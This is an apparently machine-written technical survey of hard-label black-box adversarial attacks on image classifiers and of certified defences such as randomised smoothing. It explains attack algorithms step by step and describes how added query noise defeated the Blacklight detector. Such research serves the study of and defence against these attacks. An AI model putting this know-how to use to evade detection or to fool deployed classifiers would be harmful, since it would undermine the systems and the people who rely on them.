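# Certified Robustness Against Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks, and Whether Randomised Defences Can Provide It Without Losing Accuracy

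## Hard-label attacks and the kinds of guarantee against them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". Small changes to the picture, often invisible to a person, can make the program return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces such examples to work on spam filters in 2004, and the modern methods of finding them in neural networks to 2013.

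A hard-label black-box attack searches for an adversarial example by trial and error. The attacker cannot see inside the model and learns only the label it returns for each submitted picture. Some defences randomise part of the answers to disrupt this search. This raises the questions of whether anyone can prove that the search then fails, and how many ordinary pictures the model mislabels as a result.

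A classifier receives a picture as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has d = 150,528. The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring class as the label. This divides the d-dimensional space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the top two scores tie. An adversarial example is a point just across the boundary from a correctly labelled picture.

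"Just across" needs a measure of distance, and two are common. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels. Changing every value in an ImageNet photograph by the full 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 19, so ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures can't be compared directly.

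### What the attacker sees

Attacks differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can calculate which way to change each pixel. A score-based attacker can only submit images and see the confidence scores, but a drop in the correct class's score from 0.91 to 0.90 is enough to show progress. A hard-label attacker, called "decision-based" in many papers, sees only the top label. That label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary, so a query far from the boundary returns almost no information.

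Researchers who study hard-label access think it is common in practice. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Apple's Core ML as an example of a commercial interface that withholds confidence scores, both for privacy and to save resources on mobile devices. Core ML is a framework for running models inside apps, so what an outsider can see depends on the app.

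The rest of the threat model, as described in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is fairly standard. The attacker starts from a correctly labelled picture and must produce an adversarial example within a maximum distance of it before a query budget runs out. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. A targeted attack is much harder because the model has to return one particular wrong label. The attacker may also know that a defence is in place and redesign the attack around it. This is called an adaptive attack, and the attacker still receives only labels.

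Query budgets exist because queries cost money and a long run of similar queries looks suspicious. Rate limits alone are a weak obstacle. Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute when *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) described the attack that most later work builds on or competes with.

### HopSkipJumpAttack step by step

The earliest hard-label method, the Boundary Attack, wandered along the decision boundary by proposing random moves. It kept a move if the picture stayed misclassified and discarded it otherwise. HopSkipJumpAttack, or HSJA, makes use of the discarded answers too. Write S(x′) for the highest score of any wrong class at x′ minus the score of the right class. The attacker cannot see S, but every query reveals its sign:

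φ(x′) = +1 if the label at x′ is wrong, and −1 if it is right.

The attack starts with an image that the model misclassifies, such as the original blended with increasing amounts of random noise until the label changes. This image is far from the original, and each round brings it closer in three steps.

The first step is a binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint between the original image and the misclassified one, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. For an ImageNet image, at the precision Chen and colleagues recommend for ℓ2 distance, this takes about 26 queries and ends at a point x just on the misclassified side of the boundary.

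Next comes the estimate of the boundary's direction, meaning the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. Mathematically this is the gradient ∇S. The attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, takes a tiny step δ from x along each, queries the resulting points, and computes

g = (1/B) · [φ(x + δu₁)·u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_B)·u_B].

The attack averages the directions, leaving those that lead to a wrong label unchanged and reversing those that lead back to the right one. The parts along the boundary tend to cancel, and the parts pointing across it add up. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number. In practice the attack also subtracts the mean φ value from each φ value, which steadies the estimate when x is slightly off the boundary and most answers are the same.

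Finally, the attacker steps from x along g. The initial step size is the current distance from the original divided by √t, where t is the round number, and the attacker halves it until the new point gets a wrong label. The next round starts with another binary search towards the original. For ℓ∞ distance, the attacker steps along the sign of each coordinate of g instead. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

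In a two-dimensional example, the original input is (0, 0) and the classifier mislabels every point (a, b) with 3a + 4b > 12. The nearest point on the boundary 3a + 4b = 12 is 2.4 away from the original, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The attacker starts from the misclassified point (6, 0). A binary search between that point and the original tries a = 3 (right label), 4.5 (wrong), 3.75 (right) and 4.125 (wrong), and closes in on (4, 0), which is 4 away from the original.

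With δ = 0.1 and, for simplicity, four directions along the axes, the points (4.1, 0) and (4, 0.1) get the wrong label, so they contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1). The points (3.9, 0) and (4, −0.1) get the right label, so their directions, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), are reversed and also contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1). After four queries, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points 8 degrees away from the true direction. A step of length 4 in this direction leads to about (6.83, 2.83), well inside the misclassified region. The binary search back towards the origin then stops at (2.58, 1.07), reducing the distance from 4 to 2.79. A second round with the same four directions reduces it to 2.58.

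Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is sound in the following sense. Suppose x lies exactly on the boundary, and suppose that near x the gradient of S changes no faster than a constant L times the distance moved. Then the expected value of g satisfies

cos(angle between E[g] and ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

As δ approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the expected estimate aligns with the true direction. The proof divides the sphere of directions into a cap that leads across the boundary, a cap that leads back, and a belt between them. The boundary's curvature can produce a misleading answer only in the belt, which narrows as δ shrinks.

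The theorem concerns the average over all possible draws, so it doesn't account for the error in a particular draw. In the example, the boundary is straight and L is 0, so the expected estimate is exact for any δ; the whole error of 8 degrees comes from using only four directions. The theorem also doesn't cover points off the boundary, and a binary search always stops slightly off it. Both the search and the average treat every label as correct, which a defence can exploit by randomising its answers.

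### How few queries the newest attacks need

HSJA was a large improvement when it was published. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, its median ℓ2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56 on one standard network, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. HSJA needed more queries on ImageNet, where its median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000.

Much of the progress since then, for ℓ∞ distance, comes from no longer estimating the gradient. RayS considers only directions that push every colour value up or down by the same amount, and improves a direction by flipping the signs of whole blocks at a time. It measures the distance to the boundary along each candidate direction by binary search, which takes about ten queries. In *ADBA* (2025), Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better. The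 attacker can learn this in about four queries by finding a distance at which one direction gives a wrong label and the other does not. Liu and colleagues added a better starting direction in DPAttack. They build it from the frequency content of the picture, without any queries, and then flip patches that follow its pattern.

| Attack | Tested by | Goal | Network | ℓ∞ limit | Query budget | Success |
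|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | Wang and colleagues | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 12.7% |
| RayS | Wang and colleagues | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.8% |
| ADBA (best variant) | Wang and colleagues | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.5% |
| DPAttack | Liu and colleagues | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 50 | 55% |
| DPAttack | Liu and colleagues | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
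| GuidedRay | Yuan and colleagues | one chosen label | DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 24.6% |
| GuidedRay | Yuan and colleagues | one chosen label | DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% |

All of these results are on ImageNet. The best ADBA variant succeeded on at least 99.5% of pictures on each of six networks, with median query counts between 115 and 273. DPAttack, limited to 1,000 queries, had a median of 36. These medians count only successful attacks, so they make a method that fails on hard pictures look more efficient than it is, but so few attacks failed here that the distortion is small. Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services at the same ℓ∞ limit. They changed the top label for every picture they tried on Imagga and Google, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent, using about 20 queries on average.

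The 12.7% success rate given for HSJA is somewhat doubtful. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of their images were within 0.05. The 12.7% figure is inconsistent with that, since it allowed twice as many queries. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, but it is a reason to trust the new attacks' own success rates more than their margin over HSJA.

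The gains are also large for ℓ2 distance. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, adds momentum to the search, so that each update extrapolates along the path of earlier ones. After 10,000 queries against Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, the mean distance was 11.65 for HSJA and 3.92 for the new method. A version that also uses information from two other networks held by the attacker reached 9.91 after 2,000 queries and 3.05 after 10,000.

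Targeted attacks still need many queries, even at the loose ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, because the attacker must first find a direction that leads to the chosen class. The GuidedRay results in the table assume the attacker has one example image of that class. With 30 examples, the success rate within 5,000 queries rises from 40.2% to 77.4%.

These success rates count only pictures that the model labels correctly before the attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore the clean accuracy (the share of ordinary pictures labelled correctly) times one minus the success rate. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy has 2% accuracy under an attack with a 97.5% success rate.

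### Certificates, query bounds and narrower proofs

A defender who wants more than a good test result can try to prove a guarantee, but guarantees described as "provable" vary greatly in strength.

An existence certificate proves that, for a given picture x with correct label y, the classifier returns y for every x′ within a stated distance r of x. The proof concerns only the classifier, so no attacker can find an adversarial example within that distance, whatever they know and however many queries they make. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture, is the best-known way to get such a certificate for a large network.

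A query-bound guarantee is a proof that no strategy using at most Q label queries has more than a small probability of finding an adversarial example within distance r of the input. It limits the chance of finding such examples, which may well exist.

An attack-specific analysis is a proof that one step of one kind of attack stops working, for instance that HSJA's average no longer points across the boundary. The proof does not cover other attacks or other versions of the same attack.

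An invented classifier shows how much these can differ. Its inputs are again points in the plane, with the original at (0, 0) and the wrong label beyond the line 3a + 4b = 12, but for any point within 0.3 of the line the system now tosses a fair coin between the right and the wrong label. Suppose HSJA has reached a point on the line and queries points 0.1 away from it. All of them lie in the coin-toss strip, so φ is +1 or −1 with equal chance whatever the direction u, and the expected value of φ·u is exactly zero. This is a correct theorem, and it means that HSJA cannot estimate a useful direction at that point, however many queries it makes.

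But an attacker who may move a distance of 3 doesn't need the estimate. About one in seven points at distance 3 from the origin lies beyond the strip and always gets the wrong label, so random guessing finds one after about seven queries. At distance 3, this system therefore has an attack-specific analysis but no existence certificate and no useful query bound. A guarantee needs to state the distance it covers, because at distance 2 the same system does have an existence certificate. The strip begins 2.1 from the origin, and every point nearer than that is certain to get the right label.

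A small change to the example gives a query bound without a certificate. The system now has no line or strip, and returns the wrong label only inside a disc of radius 0.003, whose centre the defender picks at random within distance 3 of the origin and keeps secret. A single query hits the disc with a probability of at most one in a million, which is the ratio of the areas. The attacker learns from a miss only that the disc doesn't cover that point, so basing later queries on earlier answers doesn't help, and 1,000 queries succeed with a probability of at most 0.1%. There is still no certificate, because an adversarial example exists, and an attacker who steals the disc's coordinates needs only one query.

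An existence certificate at a given distance therefore implies a query bound for any budget, but the converse does not hold. A query bound also depends on assumptions about the world outside the model, such as that the attacker cannot pool the budgets of many accounts or learn the secret some other way.

An empirical defence has none of these proofs and has only been shown to withstand the attacks tried against it. NIST reports that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that their inventors had tested against weak ones, and cites one project that broke 13 such defences with adaptive attacks. A recent example is Blacklight, which looks for runs of nearly identical queries. It flagged DPAttack in more than three quarters of trials, but the detection rate fell to zero when Liu and colleagues added random noise to the attack's queries.

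An empirical defence can still be useful. Adversarial training, which teaches the model to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training, has survived years of attempts to break it. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it cut GuidedRay's success rate within 5,000 queries from 81% to 5.7%. We can't tell from this result how well a better attack would do, and adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat.

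### When the same picture can get different labels

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a picture has one label, which may not be true under a randomised defence. Suppose a system has a flip rate of 5%, meaning that it returns a label other than the model's own choice at random on 5% of queries. An attacker who submits the unaltered picture 20 times then has a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. It would be odd to count that as a successful attack, since the attacker has found nothing, but also odd to require a picture that gets a wrong label every time, since there may be none under such a defence.

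Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, met this problem when they attacked smoothed classifiers, whose votes can come out differently from one query to the next. Their solution is to attach a level to the definition. A picture x′ is an adversarial example at level P if the system gives it a wrong label with probability at least P:

Pr[the label returned for x′ is wrong] ≥ P.

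Maho and colleagues take "wrong" to mean different from the label that an ideal version of the classifier, with an unlimited number of votes, gives to the original. In the coin-toss example, the nearest adversarial example at level 1/2 is 2.1 from the origin, and at any higher level it is 2.7 away. They expect attackers to want a level P above 1/2, but the right level depends on the use. An attacker who gets a single attempt at a face-recognition gate needs P close to 1, whereas one who can retry many times can accept a much lower P. Once the level is fixed, the guarantees carry over. An existence certificate, for example, becomes a proof that no picture within distance r reaches level P.

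The clean accuracy of a randomised system is the probability that it labels a picture correctly on a single query, averaged over the test pictures. If a model labels 80% of pictures correctly, adding a flip rate of 5% on every query makes one in twenty of those correct answers wrong, which leaves 76%. Flips on the other pictures can add at most one percentage point, if they all land on the right label. Sending each test picture through the system once gives a fair measurement, and on 10,000 pictures repeated runs will differ by only about 0.2 of a percentage point.

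An evaluator can easily overstate the defended system's accuracy by querying each picture many times and scoring the most frequent label. This hides the flips, so the system appears to keep its full 80%. Testing the underlying model with the defence switched off produces the same error. A user who submits a picture once and acts on the answer gets 76 or 77% accuracy.

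## Randomised smoothing: a certificate that holds against any attacker

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g that decides by vote. To label a picture x, the system makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every colour value of each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.25, a typical colour value moves by about a quarter of the full brightness range. With exact probabilities in place of a finite vote, the definition is

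g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

So g is deterministic and gives each picture one label. Only the finite vote that estimates this label can vary between queries.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of adding noise to a calculation so that no single person's record can noticeably change the result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and co-authors treated pixels as the records. If noise hides the effect of any small change to the pixels, that change can't alter the most likely label. Their defence, PixelDP, produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but the distances they could prove were smaller than the true ones. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest distance that can be proved from the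 vote and gave the method its present name.

### The certified radius

Take a picture x, and suppose f gives the right label to a noisy copy of it with probability p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then gives the right label to every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

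To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the picture by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies that used to be rare become common. All we know about f is that it mislabels 1% of the old cloud. The attacker's best case is that this 1% consists of the points whose likelihood grows most under the shift. For two bell-curve clouds of equal width, that growth depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst arrangement is therefore a flat wall at right angles to δ, with every point beyond it mislabelled. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, makes this precise.)

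A wall that cuts off 1% of the original cloud stands 2.33 standard deviations from x, at a distance of 0.58. After a shift of length ‖δ‖ towards the wall, f still labels at least this share of the copies correctly:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For a shift of 0.5, the share is 63%. The majority vote can't change until the centre of the noise distribution reaches the decision boundary, where the share falls to one half. The argument also works with a thousand classes, because we can treat all the wrong labels as one class. If the most common wrong label has a known probability p_B, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can be larger than the radius from grouping the wrong labels.

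The straight-line classifier from earlier, which mislabels every point with 3a + 4b > 12, has exactly this kind of straight boundary, 2.4 from the origin. With σ = 1, about 99.2% of noisy copies of the origin get the right label, and the formula returns 2.4, the true distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify more than R from p alone, since f might have such a boundary. Most networks don't, so g may be safe well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which the vote is the same everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

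The theorem makes no assumption about f, which can be a network of any size or design and can give random answers. Earlier certification methods had to track how a change spreads through a particular network, and none worked for networks large enough for ImageNet.

### Why unlimited queries don't help

Every picture within R of x has the same label under g, so the theorem gives a full existence certificate. HSJA, for example, cannot find an adversarial picture within R of x, however many queries it makes.

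The distance a certificate covers matters, though. Cohen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change ten pixels by 80 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. On undefended ImageNet networks, HSJA typically gets about that close to the original image after 20,000 queries. The fastest recent attacks allow much larger changes, up to an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.58 covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.0015, less than half of one brightness level, so it guarantees nothing against RayS or DPAttack at their usual settings.

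### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Calculate from the count a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true p with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
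4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and return the candidate label with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new because a label chosen for being the most common in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. Each picture's certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Across the 500 ImageNet pictures that Cohen and colleagues certified, the expected number of wrong certificates is therefore at most 0.5.

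The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this cap for σ = 0.25, along with the radius when exactly 99% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies (n) | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
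| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 1.09 |

After a point, using ten times as many noisy copies of a picture increases the certified radius very little. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on a 2018-era graphics card.

Ordinary labelling takes less computation because it doesn't need a radius. The system takes perhaps 100 votes and abstains unless the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. The probability that it returns a label other than g's is at most α. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, 100 votes took 0.15 seconds and gave the correct label for 65% of pictures, with abstentions on 12%. With 10,000 votes, accuracy rose to 69% and abstentions fell to 1%.

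An attacker can exploit the remaining randomness by resubmitting the same picture, but gains little. Over 1,000 submissions, the probability of getting at least one wrong label is up to 63%. But under the definition Maho and colleagues proposed, no picture inside the certified radius is an adversarial example at any level above 0.1%, provided the attacker can't predict the noise.

An attacker can force an abstention much more easily than a wrong answer. In the worst case for p = 0.99, a shift of 0.5 leaves 63% of the copies correctly labelled, and a vote among 100 copies then ends in abstention nearly four times out of five. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the right label keeps a comfortable lead. An operator who returns the majority label instead of abstaining loses the 0.1% limit on wrong answers.

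### What the original certificates cost

The noise in one copy of an ImageNet picture, with an ℓ2 length of about 97 at σ = 0.25, is far larger than the changes the certificate covers. Networks trained on clean pictures do badly on such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated distance. The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in per cent, were as follows:

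| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.50. An undefended ResNet-50 with ordinary training classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly. The certificate therefore lowers accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points at the lowest noise level and by more than 30 at the highest. More noise increases R in the formula but also hides details that distinguish the classes.

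Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, whose small pictures tolerate less noise. At σ = 0.25, a 110-layer network had 77% clean accuracy and 42% certified accuracy at distance 0.5. Networks of this design usually reach 93 or 94% clean accuracy without a defence. Even at σ = 0.12, too little noise to certify anything at distance 0.5, clean accuracy was only 83%.

These were still large improvements on PixelDP, which had certified 16% of ImageNet pictures at distance 0.5, with 33% clean accuracy. In 2020, a method called MACER, which trains the network to maximise the certified radius directly, raised the certified figure to 57%, with 68% clean accuracy.

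### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a special classifier for every noise level takes a lot of computation, and it rules out using the best existing models. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including the denoiser and classifier combined. With the early denoisers, this method could not compete with specially trained classifiers. It certified 33% of ImageNet pictures at distance 0.5, with 60% clean accuracy.

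Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so they have already learned to clean up pictures at many noise levels. At each step, the model expects a picture multiplied by √α (a different α from the failure probability above) plus noise with variance 1 − α. This matches smoothing noise of variance

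σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The system finds the step with the right α, scales the noisy copy by √α and uses the model to estimate the clean picture. This single estimate led to better labels than running all the remaining steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the full process destroys information by adding noise again at each step, then fills in details that may belong to the wrong class.

The smoothed system combined the diffusion model with BEiT, a large classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly when undefended. It had 82.8% clean accuracy and certified 71.1% of pictures at distance 0.5. At 1.0 it certified 54.3%, but the noise level needed for that lowered clean accuracy to 77.1%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, with 63.0% of pictures certified at 0.5. Fine-tuning the classifier raised clean accuracy to 91.2% and the certified share to 65.5%.

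"For free" in the title means that the main results need no training. Clean accuracy still fell by 5.8 points on ImageNet and 9.8 on CIFAR-10 at the lowest noise levels. Comparing different networks can hide this loss. The defended BEiT's 82.8% on ImageNet is higher than an undefended ResNet-50 achieves, but BEiT is a much stronger classifier and had extra training data. The method is also slow to run. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify one ImageNet copy, so a vote of 100 would take two and a half minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

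Part of the remaining loss comes from the denoiser's mistakes, according to Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. If the actual noise is σε and the diffusion model estimates it as σε̂, the cleaned picture is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The same estimation error therefore does more damage at higher noise levels, and the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that most misleads the classifier, then train it on the resulting pictures. They report a new best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The certificate is unchanged, so the gain comes entirely from raising p.

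### "Without sacrificing clean accuracy"

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim for a defence called HyCAS. HyCAS replaces the layers of a network with three parallel streams, adds random noise inside them, and limits the output's Lipschitz constant to 2, so a change of length ‖δ‖ in the picture moves the average scores by at most 2‖δ‖. The top score can fall by that much while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so if the top score leads by Δ, no change shorter than Δ/4 can reverse the order. HyCAS also calculates an ordinary smoothing certificate.

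The claim about clean accuracy depends on the baseline, because Dhar and colleagues compare HyCAS with other defences, all of which have already lost some accuracy. On ImageNet it reaches 72.3% with a ResNet-50, the highest in their comparison but about 4 points below the usual undefended figure. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 85.4% with a 110-layer network, a loss of about 8 points. In separate tests on four medical image datasets, it is slightly ahead of plain adversarial training on one and 0.6 to 0.9 points behind on the other three. Elsewhere in the paper, Dhar and colleagues mention a "modest reduction in clean accuracy", which describes the results better than the abstract does.

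The comparison also leaves out diffusion-denoised smoothing, which the next table adds. All figures are percentages on ImageNet. The clean figures are for the noise level used at distance 0.5, while the figures at 1.0 and 2.0 are for the noise level that did best at each distance.

| Defence | Undefended network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | about 76 | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
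| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 88.6 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| HyCAS, 2026 | about 76 | 72.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 24.8 |

The 2022 system is well ahead at all three distances, but it uses a far larger network. HyCAS loses slightly less accuracy relative to the undefended network, about 4 points against 5.8 for the 2022 system. This is real progress for a ResNet-50, but the defended network takes about 15 times as long to run.

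The way HyCAS combines its two certificates can also invalidate the guarantee. The published procedure returns the label with the larger radius, but each radius applies only to its own classifier. Suppose both classifiers label a picture correctly, with a smoothing radius of 0.5 and a Lipschitz radius of 0.3. At a distance of 0.45 from that picture, the smoothing classifier may have a radius of only 0.05, while the Lipschitz classifier may have switched to a wrong label with a radius of 0.15. The procedure then returns the wrong label, although it had certified the correct one up to a distance of 0.5. Reporting the two certificates separately, an option Dhar and colleagues also describe, avoids this.

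### Owners who can only query the model

A company that rents a classifier through a web service can't retrain or inspect it. Denoised smoothing still works, because the company can add and remove the noise on its own machines, then send the cleaned copies to the service and count the labels it returns. Salman and co-authors did this with online vision services and described it as the first provable defence of such services. Their method came close to the results of Cohen and colleagues when they had full access to the classifier, but fell short with query access alone because they couldn't fit the denoiser to that classifier.

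Certifying a single picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes 100,000 queries to the service. The certificate also covers only the company's own smoothed system, not the underlying service, which an attacker with an account can query directly.

Zhang and co-authors later fitted the denoiser to the classifier by zeroth-order optimisation, which uses many queries to estimate how a small adjustment to the denoiser would change the classifier's output, much as HSJA estimates the direction of a boundary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, object that the resulting radii are small and cover only ℓ2 distance.

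Their own system, DUCD, queries the original model on a set of pictures and trains a copy, called a surrogate, to reproduce the model's scores. It then smooths and certifies the surrogate, choosing the shape of the noise to make the certified radius as large as possible. Li and colleagues report certified accuracy more than 20% above earlier black-box defences and close to that of defences with full access to the model.

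However, DUCD certifies only the surrogate. To get the guarantee, users have to use the surrogate's answers instead of the original model's, and the original remains as easy to attack as before. The training method also uses the original model's scores, so it needs changes to work with a service that returns only labels.

For general distances, DUCD's stated radius may also be too large, because it comes from a search that can miss the shortest change able to defeat the vote. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many trial solutions move towards the best one found so far. The formula of Cohen and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a proof about every possible direction.

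### Wrong labels with large certificates

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, which is useful only if the label is correct. Researchers know the correct labels when they measure certified accuracy, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't, and may be tempted to treat a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

The Shadow Attack of 2020 exploited this by altering a picture so heavily that it landed deep inside the region of a wrong class, where the system issued a large certificate for the wrong label. The attack favoured smooth shifts in brightness and colour to keep the change inconspicuous. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, a 2026 conference paper by Vo, Haq and colleagues, achieves the same with much smaller changes. Its attack, GhostCert, finds the parts of the picture that most influence the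 classifier and then changes only those, following the outlines of the objects.

In one example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert changed it by an ℓ2 distance of 4 and obtained a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack needed a distance of 13.28 to obtain a radius of 1.14. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced wrong labels for nearly all pictures, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. Against DensePure, a defence that combines a diffusion denoiser with a large BEiT classifier, GhostCert succeeded between 30% and 100% of the time, depending on how large a change was allowed.

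None of this contradicts the theorem, as Vo and colleagues make clear. Two certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so the attacker in the example had to move the picture by at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, and moved it by 4. The original certificate didn't cover that distance. But an operator can't use the radius to screen out attacks. GhostCert also caused many abstentions when it failed to produce the intended label. With a change of length 2 at σ = 0.50, it made a smoothed ResNet-50 abstain on 84% of pictures.

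GhostCert is a white-box attack, and a hard-label attacker would find it much harder to steer a picture towards a large radius without seeing any scores. An operator can accidentally remove that obstacle by publishing the radius with each label. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p), the radius reveals the share of votes behind the label. The attacker can then watch the radius shrink as a picture approaches the boundary and grow again on the other side, which amounts to a score-based attack on a system meant to return only labels.

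## Smoothed classifiers under hard-label attack

The certificate for a smoothed classifier covers the ideal classifier g, but an attacker queries the deployed system, which takes a vote over n noisy copies of the input and matches g only as n tends to infinity. In 2022, Maho and colleagues started from this gap and ran hard-label attacks on smoothing as a deployed defence, because earlier papers had treated a certificate as making attacks unnecessary.

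The two classifiers differ most near the decision boundary of g. At a point exactly on the boundary, half of the noisy copies get a wrong label, so the vote is as likely to be wrong as right, however large n is. Close to the boundary, the vote is reliable only if n is large enough. The earlier picture had p = 0.99 and a certified radius of 0.58 at σ = 0.25. After a worst-case shift of 0.5, 63% of its noisy copies still get the right label, so g is correct. If all the wrong votes go to one label, a vote among 100 copies returns the wrong label about 0.3% of the time, while a vote among ten returns it 12% of the time and ties in another 17% of cases. Someone who submits the shifted picture to the ten-vote system 20 times will very probably see a wrong label, even though the picture is inside the certified radius and the certificate for g is correct.

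### The experiment

Maho and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 smoothed by voting over 10, 50 or 100 noisy copies of each image, using 200 random images from ImageNet's validation set. Smoothing the ordinary network without retraining lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points at σ = 0.05 and about 12 at σ = 0.15. A ResNet-50 retrained on noisy images, following Cohen and colleagues, also lost about 12 points when smoothed, but at a higher noise level of σ = 0.25.

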